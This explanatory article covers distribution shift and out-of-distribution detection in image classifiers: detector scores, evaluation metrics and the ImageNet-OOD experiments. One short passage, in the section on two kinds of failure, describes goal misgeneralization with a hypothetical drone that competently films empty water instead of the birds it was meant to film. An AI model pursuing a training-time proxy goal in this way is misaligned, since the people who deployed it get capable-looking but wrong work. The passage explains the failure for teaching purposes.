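# New classes, changed inputs and broken spurious correlations: which kinds of novelty predict failure

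## Three kinds of novelty and how detectors score an input

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Textbook training methods assume there is no such difference, but in practice there nearly always is. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that took a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. Some shifts do little harm and others ruin a system's performance, so engineers often attach a novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, to the trained system. The detector scores each input and flags it as unfamiliar when the score passes a threshold. How well a flag predicts failure depends on the kind of novelty and on what the score measures.

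A classifier is trained to label photographs of birds as "waterbird" or "landbird". In its training photographs the weather is clear, and most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, as in Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers use to study misleading backgrounds. The classifier is then given four new photographs. The first shows a duck on a lake in thick fog. The duck and the lake are familiar, but the low contrast is new, and "waterbird" is still the right label. The second shows a cat in a living room. Both the animal and the setting are new, and neither label is right. The third shows a boat on a lake. Neither label is right here either, but the setting is familiar. The fourth shows a duck on a forest path. The training set has many ducks and many forest paths, but few photographs with both.

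### Changed inputs and new classes

Let $X$ stand for the input (here a photograph) and $Y$ for the correct label. The data follow a joint distribution, which splits into how often each input occurs and how labels go with inputs:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X).$$

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution differs between training and test. Covariate shift is the special case in which the inputs change and the correct answer for any given input does not:

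$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y\mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X).$$

The foggy duck belongs here. Fog changes the pixels, but a duck in fog is a waterbird whenever the picture turns up.

The term "covariate shift" goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. A covariate is a statistician's input variable. Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases differ from the population of interest. He weighted each observation by how common its covariate is in the population divided by how common it is in the sample. If foggy pictures make up 1% of the training set and 10% of the pictures in use, each foggy training picture counts ten times. This method can't correct for fog if the training set has no foggy pictures.

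Covariate shift need not cause errors. In the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer risk from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is but not the risk that goes with it, so a model that had the risks right before the ban still has them right afterwards. Errors can arise when the model is only an approximation. A straight line fitted to a curve can be accurate where the training points are dense and very inaccurate elsewhere. Image classifiers are also approximations, and training on clear-weather images does little to determine what they compute from foggy ones.

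The cat and the boat raise a different problem. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define semantic shift by the labels. The test labels and the training labels have no member in common,

$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} = \emptyset,$$

so every test label had probability zero in training. A more accurate classifier with the same two answers would not help, since both answers are wrong. New classes bring new inputs with them, of course (the living room changes $P(X)$ too), so it is the label that separates semantic from covariate shift. And people can disagree about where a new class begins: a breed of dog absent from training is a new class to one researcher and a new look for the class "dog" to another.

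Usage is not settled either. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' list of shifts does not include new classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays fixed. Read literally, this means that the same photographs get different labels, which excludes the cat because no such photograph appeared in training. But their experiments use images from unseen categories, so the definition by disjoint labels fits those experiments better than their own formula does.

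### The formal status of a broken correlation

The duck on the forest path involves a spurious feature, a cue that accompanied the correct answer in training but doesn't make that answer correct. In this case, water in the background accompanied the label "waterbird". In a broken spurious correlation, the cue stops accompanying the answer or starts accompanying the opposite one. Mathematically, this is not a separate third category alongside covariate and semantic shift.

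Suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs: 450 waterbirds on water, 50 waterbirds on land, 450 landbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. In use the pairing flips, with 450 waterbirds on land, 50 on water, 450 landbirds on water and 50 on land. Waterbirds still appear in half of the pictures, as do water backgrounds. Only the frequencies of the combinations have changed. But the background alone now predicts the opposite bird, because the share of water pictures that show a waterbird has fallen from 90% in training to 10% in use.

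Whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has also changed depends on how fully the picture determines the label. When the bird is in plain view, the picture determines it completely. A clearly visible duck on a path is a waterbird with probability 1 in both sets, and only the frequency of such pictures has changed. Formally, this is covariate shift, as in the fog example.

Now suppose the labels are noisy, so the same picture can carry either label. The bird is a grey blob that could equally be a duck or a crow, and its label comes from a field notebook. The background is the picture's only evidence of the label. A blob over water is a waterbird with probability 0.9 at the training frequencies and 0.1 at the new ones, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. If the data mix blobs with clear pictures, $P(X)$ changes too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention changes in both only for completeness, because they considered them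 rare and so hard as to be impossible to solve.

They also restrict covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Where the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, they look at $P(X\mid Y)$ instead, and they call it concept shift when that changes while the class frequencies stay the same. A bird's species plausibly produces its appearance in the photograph. Waterbirds remain half of the data when the pairing flips, but most of their pictures now have land in them, so on this reading the flip is concept shift. If an annotator assigns the label by looking at the picture, the input determines the label and the flip is covariate shift again. Storkey, in a chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, similarly warns that when the inputs do not cause the labels and some hidden variable changes,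 $P(Y\mid X)$ changes with it, and a model's good record in stable conditions does not show that it will still perform well.

The formal name for a broken correlation therefore depends on assumptions about where the labels come from. Identifying one requires knowing which cue makes the answer correct, which neither $P(X)$ nor the list of labels specifies. The damage depends on whether the trained network relies on the spurious cue, so the same change in backgrounds may ruin one classifier's accuracy and leave another's unchanged. This is reason enough to treat broken correlations separately in practice.

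### From a photograph to a score

Yang and colleagues define a detector as a scoring function $s$ with a threshold $\tau$. An input counts as in-distribution, meaning drawn from the same source as the training data, if $s(x) \geq \tau$, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. The three most common scores use numbers that the classifier already computes. In a neural network, the next-to-last layer produces a long list of numbers called the input's features. The final layer turns these features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which yields probabilities that add up to 1.

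Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest of those probabilities:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a simple baseline for other methods to beat. MSP measures how strongly the network favours one known answer over the others, but not whether any of them fits. It can also be high for no good reason, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average confidence was 91%. Familiar inputs tend to score higher than that, so MSP is still useful for ranking inputs, even though the percentage on its own can mislead.

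The energy score keeps something that MSP throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant called the temperature, here set to 1. Familiar inputs have low energy, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. The question is how much support the input gives to the known classes taken together. Take a photograph with logits 6 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", and another with logits 2 and −3. The gap is 5 in both cases, and the softmax depends only on gaps, so both photographs get an MSP of 0.993. Their negative energies are about 6.01 and 2.01. Liu and colleagues express the relation as an identity,

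$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x),$$

which shows that MSP subtracts out the overall level of the logits. The level is informative because ordinary training pushes the energy of training examples down. In a real pair from their experiments, the classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A CIFAR-10 image and a house number from a different dataset, SVHN, had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

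Mahalanobis distance goes back one layer, to the features. Write $e(x)$ for the feature list of an input, $\mu_c$ for the average feature list of training class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the training features vary in each direction. The score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c),$$

the squared distance to the nearest class centre, with a minus sign so that high again means familiar. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ does the scaling. If one feature has a variance of 1 in training and another a variance of 100, a displacement of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance along the tight feature and only 0.09 along the loose one (assuming that the two are uncorrelated). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, state the question for scores of this family: are the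 input's features far from the features of the training data? For MSP and its relatives, they put it as whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign. As their title suggests, they hold that neither question is the one a detector is supposed to settle, which is whether the input comes from a different distribution.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare detectors using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. If three familiar photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three novel ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, there are nine pairs of one familiar and one novel photograph. The familiar photograph scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is eight out of nine, or 89%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

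A deployed detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not use. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when $\tau$ is set so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. With only three familiar photographs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so $\tau$ is 0.6. It then also accepts the novel photograph that scores 0.7, which makes the false positive rate one in three.

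FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy and cut FPR95 from 51% to 33%, averaged over six sets of novel images, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, a set of texture photographs, energy improved FPR95 but lowered AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. The gains also do not carry over to harder data. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand categories, and found that scores of the MSP and energy type had an average FPR95 above 60%, meaning that they classed most of the novel images as familiar.

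Neither measure depends on how rare novel inputs are. The FPR95 threshold is set so that the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs. If one photograph in a thousand is novel, a thousand photographs will produce about fifty false alarms and at most one correct one. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups being compared differ greatly in size, so they also reported a measure based on precision.

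A detector may also have a poor AUROC because the network's features don't separate the new inputs from the training classes, which no choice of threshold or formula can fix. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and the dogs landed among the cats in feature space. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The bird classifier could go wrong on the boat in the same way if its features respond mainly to water.

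A high AUROC doesn't show which kind of novelty a detector has found. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 models, using altered images, such as flipped ones, and images with new content, such as butterflies. The detectors separated familiar images from novel ones well, but identifying the type of novelty from the scores was much less accurate because the types had overlapping score ranges. The paper also proves that, if different inputs can share a score, any single-number score has at least two different shifts that leave its distribution unchanged. For example, if a duck on a lake and a duck on a path both score 0.95, replacing many of the lake images with path images doesn't change the distribution of scores. A detector that relies on that score then flags the shifted data no more often than the original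 data. The proof shows that such shifts exist, but how often they occur in practice has to be measured.

### Two detection tasks

New-class detection aims to flag inputs from categories absent from training, whatever the model answers. Failure detection aims to flag inputs that the model gets wrong, whatever the cause. Suppose the bird classifier labels the foggy duck correctly but calls the duck on the path a landbird. A perfect new-class detector flags the cat and the boat and passes both ducks. A perfect failure detector flags the cat, the boat and the duck on the path, along with any clear, ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that whether an input belongs to a new class depends only on the data, while whether it is a failure also depends on the model.

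Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated predicting errors and detecting novel data as two problems, though they used MSP for both. In one of their experiments, a network labelled parts of speech in newspaper text. MSP distinguished the network's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 96%, but distinguished newspaper text from weblogs, which are close in style, with an AUROC of only 61%. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other.

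### Two kinds of failure

A competence failure is one in which the system can no longer carry out its task. For example, a drone might be built to film waterbirds and trained at lakes where every waterbird sat on the water. In fog, it may lose its bearings, fly into a tree or return footage with no clear subject. Its behaviour is no longer coherent, so an observer who did not know its goal could still tell that something was wrong.

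Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which the system still acts capably but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. When the ducks have walked onto the grass, the same drone may fly smoothly to the middle of the lake, hold the camera steady and film open water. During training, "film the lake" and "film the waterbirds" produced the same flights, so the drone could succeed by pursuing either goal. Crash counts and image sharpness would look normal, so someone has to compare the footage with the drone's intended purpose to find the fault.

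## New objects in familiar photographs: the ImageNet-OOD experiments

A detector can flag a new class for the wrong reason. If the photographs of new objects are blurrier than the training photographs, a score that responds only to blur will seem to be good at detecting new classes. To rule this out, an experimenter needs new classes in photographs that otherwise resemble the training set. Yang and colleagues built such a set, ImageNet-OOD, for classifiers trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

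### Building a set of new classes that look ordinary

Earlier test sets had two faults. Some contained familiar things under new names. ImageNet-O, for example, has a class "pastry dough", although "dough" is already an ImageNet-1K class. The C-OOD benchmark has a class "basin", and many of its pictures look just like those in ImageNet-1K's "lakeside". The benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such pictures as familiar. Other sets changed the look of the pictures as well as the class. Researchers often used iNaturalist, SUN or Texture, each of which covers a narrow domain (species, scenes and surface patterns). OpenImage-O is more varied, but its pictures come from a different collection, so a detector can pick up differences between the collections.

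Yang and colleagues took their new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. All of its pictures went through the same collection process, and its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The team first removed every ImageNet-1K class and every category above or below one in the hierarchy. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because some of its pictures show ice cream, a training class. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet groups living things inconsistently. It doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", even though pictures of herbivores include cattle. ImageNet-OOD therefore has no animal or plant classes, and results on it may not carry over to new species.

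That left 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each by eye with a thousand training classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so the team compared only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent in the hierarchy, as "microwave" and "coffee maker" do under "kitchen appliance". This cut the work to 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another 6 removing mislabelled pictures. They wanted to avoid pairs such as "viola" and "violin", which people can hardly tell apart in a photograph. They also wanted to avoid "aqualung", because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a training class. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in WordNet, so comparing only sister classes would miss that overlap, and a few others like it may remain.

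### Detectors rank sketches as more novel than new objects

The team used three existing datasets for the opposite case, in which familiar classes have a new look. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all thousand classes. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet-1K photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

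A cartoon may simply differ more from a photograph than one photograph does from another, so a fair comparison needs changes of similar size. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each picture to the closest ImageNet-1K picture, using the features of a separate network that had learned from other photographs without labels. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, so that the pictures in a subset had similar distances. They then computed how well a detector separated each subset from ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. For each dataset they fitted a line,

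$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{distance}.$$

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval of $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. So at the same visual distance, energy flagged a cartoon of a familiar thing more readily than a photograph of a new thing. Two newer scores, ViM (which combines features with logits) and ReAct (which caps unusually strong activations before scoring), showed the same pattern. For MSP the two intervals overlapped. The intercept $\alpha$ is only the fitted value at distance zero, so a difference in $\alpha$ alone would be weak evidence if the slopes differed. But for energy and ViM, the confidence bands around the two lines also did not overlap over the plotted distances.

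The team illustrated the effect with a photograph of an ostrich. ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. The team then zoomed in on the bird, which changed nothing relevant to its class. ResNet-50 still labelled the picture correctly, with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Its rank fell further under the other methods, to above 83.7% of ImageNet-OOD under energy, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct.

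They also ran seven detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned from any data, so no picture should be more familiar to it than another, and the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors ranked blurred photographs as more novel than clear ones, and noisy photographs as more familiar. Low-level patterns can therefore change these scores without any learning. This doesn't explain the result on ImageNet-R, because untrained networks tended to rank the renditions as more familiar than photographs, while the trained one ranked them as less familiar. The AUROC of about 50% on ImageNet-OOD suggests that its pictures do resemble ImageNet-1K's in their low-level patterns.

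The main experiment covered nine scores and 13 convolutional networks. Of the scores not yet described, Max-Logit is the largest logit, KNN is the distance to the nearest training features, Max-Cosine compares only the direction of the features with each class, and ASH-B removes a large share of the activations before scoring. The table gives average AUROC in per cent. In the first column, the familiar pictures are sketches of known classes, and the detector should rank them above photographs of new objects. In the next two, the familiar pictures are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. The last column is for failure detection, where the detector should rank correctly labelled photographs above everything else.

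| Score | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection, photographs and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.4 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 41.0 | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 39.9 | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 38.0 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ASH-B | 41.8 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| ViM | 31.8 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
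| ReAct | 36.9 | 82.7 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 30.7 | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| KNN | 26.3 | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

Every detector falls below 50% in the first column, so each one ranks a sketch of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new object in more than half of pairs. KNN does so in almost three-quarters. All nine also fall below 50% on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, the results range from 39.7% for KNN to 55.5% for MSP.

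With the threshold set to reject 75% of the new objects, MSP also rejects 18% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier labels correctly and 42% of the correctly labelled restyled pictures in ImageNet-R. Energy rejects 19% and 61%, respectively. Switching from MSP to energy would therefore cause many more false alarms on restyled pictures without reducing them on ordinary photographs.

When the familiar images are ordinary photographs, the newer scores hardly improve on MSP. Max-Cosine does best on ImageNet-OOD, at 80.7% against 79.8% for MSP, a gain of 0.9 points. (The caption in the paper gives the best gain as 0.7, which is Max-Logit's.) The gains on OpenImage-O were much larger, at 5.5 points for ASH-B and 4.3 for ViM. Yang and colleagues found that, among the pictures on which these scores disagreed most with MSP, ViM tended to flag those that resembled textures and ASH-B those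 that contained text. OpenImage-O appeared to contain more pictures of an unusual type, which would give both scores an advantage there.

Wang and colleagues found much the same with a different set of new classes, also taken from ImageNet-21K. On the easier half of that set, Max-Logit reached 80.28% and MSP 80.16%. On ImageNet-R, where the task was to flag images whose appearance had changed, Max-Logit reached 86.71% and MSP only 80.53%. This supports the claim that the newer scores' advantage comes mostly from detecting changes in appearance. The two papers disagree more about what a detector should flag than about what the scores detect. Wang and colleagues count flags for changed appearance as successes and recommend Max-Logit and energy, because accuracy can drop when appearance changes, as when a car's vision system trained by day is used at night.

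### Why MSP still predicts errors best

In failure detection, flagging a new object is always correct, but flagging a sketch is correct only if the classifier gets it wrong. All of these errors are competence failures. MSP beats the other eight scores in the last column of the table, and it also did best on sketches, renditions and corrupted photographs. Other researchers had already found that newer scores do not beat MSP on benchmarks built for failure detection.

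The puzzle is that Max-Logit is slightly better than MSP at flagging ImageNet-OOD in one task and 2.8 points worse in the other, though new objects count as novel in both. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues separated the ordinary photographs that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for new-class detection is a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}},$$

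where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that a correctly labelled photograph ranks above a new object, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same chance for a mislabelled one. For MSP the two values were 86.9% and 54.7%. For Max-Logit they were 86.3% and 61.8%. Take an accuracy of 76% as an illustration. MSP's average is then 79.2% and Max-Logit's is 80.4%. Max-Logit lost about half a point on the correctly labelled photographs and gained 1.7 on the mislabelled ones.

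So Max-Logit accepted more of the photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, but was no better at flagging new objects. Accepting these photographs counts as correct in new-class detection, because they show known classes, but as a mistake in failure detection. A correctly labelled photograph ranked above a mislabelled one 86.4% of the time under MSP and 77.7% of the time under Max-Logit.

The formulas suggest why. A photograph with logits of 9 and 8.8 for two similar breeds of dog has a high maximum logit, so Max-Logit accepts it. But because the two logits are so close, MSP gives it a score only a little over 50% and flags it. A classifier is likely to pick the wrong label when the top logits are close. Energy behaves like Max-Logit here because it also depends on the overall level of the logits.

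A measure from Wang and colleagues weakly supports the same conclusion. Their "outlier-aware accuracy" gives credit for accepting a picture only if the model's label for it is right, and for rejecting a picture only if that label is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, it was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for Max-Logit and 0.655 for energy. Wang and colleagues recommend Max-Logit for detecting shift, but on this measure it had no advantage over MSP.

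### Is a cat a new class?

These comparisons assume that someone can tell a new class from an unusual member of an old one. Yang and colleagues give an example in which this is unclear. A classifier learns to separate dogs from vehicles and then receives a cat. The cat is a new class because the classifier's labels do not include "cat". But training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from other animals, so it may well have learned to separate animals from vehicles. In that case, the cat is an unusual animal, and "animal" is its correct label.

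ImageNet-OOD leaves out objects that do not clearly belong to a new class. It finds the common ancestor in WordNet of every pair of ImageNet-1K classes, then widens each class to a category one step below such an ancestor. How far a class widens therefore depends on the other classes in the training set. If none of them is close to "dog", that class widens to include cats, and the test set excludes them. If the classifier has learned to separate dogs from wolves, both classes stay narrow, and cats remain in the test set as a clearly new class.

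Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, think that no such clean-up can succeed. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. The label "African bush elephant" is new, but the animal hardly is, because "African elephant" is a training class. A picture with the new label "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is also a training class. The researchers therefore measured how much each picture differs from the training data in content and, separately, in style, instead of classifying it as novel or not.

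Their tool is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions and represents both as feature lists in one shared space. They trained a rotation of that space so that the first half of the rotated list carries content and the second half carries style. Text was enough for the training, since it is easy to change one part of a phrase at a time. Two phrases that name the same object in different styles had to be close in the first half, and two that name different objects in the same style had to be close in the second. The team then applied the same rotation to pictures. For a test picture $x$, the two shifts are the distances to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture $z$ in each half,

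$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{z} \text{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, z_{\text{sem}}), \qquad D_{\text{cov}}(x) = \min_{z} \text{dist}(x_{\text{cov}}, z_{\text{cov}}),$$

except that in practice they used the tenth-nearest picture to reduce noise. As a test of the split, they had CLIP label ImageNet-1K pictures from each half. The content half gave 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% of the full list, and the style half gave 7.3%.

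One study sorted 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of content shift and eight levels of style shift, and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of content shift to the highest. Style mattered less and, contrary to what the ImageNet-OOD results might suggest, an unusual style made new content harder to detect, presumably because it interferes with the features that carry the content. MSP gained 5.6 points per level of content shift and lost 2.0 per level of style shift.

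The two papers used different ranges of style. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs like those in ImageNet-1K, with few drastic style changes such as sketches or origami. To fill this gap, Long and colleagues generated pictures in 51 styles, including papercut and constructivist. On these pictures, a more extreme style did raise the scores of many detectors. Mahalanobis distance gained 2.9 points per level of style shift and 2.7 per level of content shift, while MSP gained only 0.2 per level of style shift.

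This narrows the 2023 claim that detectors respond more to appearance than to class. Content matters more in ordinary photographs, but the claim can hold when style changes drastically, much more so for Mahalanobis distance than for MSP. The comparison is rough because one level of style shift may not be the same amount of change as one level of content shift. The low levels of content shift also include the kind of doubtful cases that Yang and colleagues removed, such as animal subspecies, and a detector that accepts those is arguably not making a mistake.

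### What the classifier never had to learn

Detectors are mediocre even when the new objects are clear cases in ordinary photographs, which none of the above explains. Li and colleagues trace this to classification training itself. Their network for airplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of its own test pictures correctly, yet Mahalanobis distance computed from its features was barely better than chance at detecting dogs. Scores based on logits have the same weakness, because the network computes its logits from the features. A small network that the team trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with almost the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

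The team then asked how much of this persists in ordinary-sized networks. They took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to tell familiar pictures from new ones using the networks' features and the correct labels. The oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD on pictures it had not seen. The team calls the remaining gap irreducible error, which is a little strong, since a linear oracle only shows that no flat boundary separates the features, and a curved one might do better. Still, the oracle had more help than any real detector gets, because nobody knows in advance what the new pictures will be.

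A second source of error is that Mahalanobis distance uses all directions in which the features vary, including those that don't help detection. When the team kept only the directions that worked best for the new pictures being tested, the method's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But one cannot choose these directions in advance, because those that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on iNaturalist and Textures. Scaling by the training data's variation, which is the point of the Mahalanobis formula, also hurt. On a ResNet-50, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the team gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike.

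The ImageNet-OOD paper criticizes MSP and related detectors for confusing uncertainty about the label with novelty. Many ImageNet-1K photographs show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, so uncertainty about which label to give is justified. Although these photographs contain nothing new, the detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also label new kinds of images confidently. On the "striped" class in Textures, the detectors performed at about chance because the networks labelled striped patterns as confidently as ordinary photographs. New objects that share a misleading cue with the training pictures can also produce false confidence.

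The missing features would also explain why the newer scores gained so little over MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

### Ensembles, outlier exposure and larger models

A common proposal is to train several networks and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This separates two sources of doubt. For a network with uncertain parameters $\Theta$,

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{ambiguous input}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

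where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and $\mathcal{I}$ is mutual information. An ambiguous picture makes every network unsure in the same way, so only the first term on the right grows. The hope is that a new object makes the second term grow.

Li and colleagues reply that this term measures how much the networks still have to learn from familiar data. With unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about the parameters disappears, and so does the disagreement, even though new objects still exist. They showed this by keeping the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and estimating the uncertainty of a final layer that separates airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single network.

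The experiment covers only the last layer, and the argument is weaker for whole networks. Two deep networks can agree on every possible picture of dogs and trucks and still produce different outputs for a chair, because the familiar data don't determine those outputs. The members of an ensemble could therefore still disagree about chairs however much familiar data they had. But the argument does establish that such disagreement isn't guaranteed. If no member of the ensemble uses the features that separate dogs from cats, they may all classify the dog as a cat.

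Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The engineer adds a collection of unrelated pictures, $D_{\text{out}}$, and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell\big(f(x'),u\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added pictures. On small pictures this works very well. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised MSP's average AUROC on six sets of unfamiliar images from 93.4% to 98.6% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With larger pictures and more classes, the advantage disappeared. Using Max-Logit, the average over their new-class tests was 84.1% with ordinary training, 80.8% with outliers from a collection of places and 71.1% with outliers from a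 large set of web photographs. The places did help on ImageNet's easier new classes, where AUROC rose from 80.3% to 82.4%.

Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure worked better the more the added pictures resembled the new ones in the test. Li and colleagues saw the same when they gave a network an explicit "other" class. They trained it to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then recognized bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on familiar classes with a changed look by more than 10 points. A network trained to give low confidence on many unusual pictures may also do so on unusual pictures of familiar classes.

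Larger models trained on more data help because they learn more features than the labels require. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on an internet-scale image collection. MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 77% with a ResNet-50 to 56% with DINOv2. Even with DINOv2, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the real detectors did much worse than the oracle.

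These figures also limit another of the 2023 findings. On the ResNet-50, MSP was at least as good as the other three logit-based scores the team tried, which agrees with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose 13 networks were all convolutional. On the large DINOv2 model, the other three did better than MSP, with an FPR95 of only 45% to 47%. A better score may therefore help once the features are rich enough, though this result comes from one model and one threshold.

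Part of the apparent benefit of pretraining comes from earlier exposure to the test classes. Some of the best models in a wider comparison of 54 were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Their AUROC jumped with almost no change in accuracy. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD fall outside the ImageNet-1K labels, but they were already in these models' pretraining data. The higher AUROC may be useful to an engineer who wants to detect such objects, but it is poor evidence of how well a model detects objects that were absent from its training data.

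### Counting restyled objects as familiar

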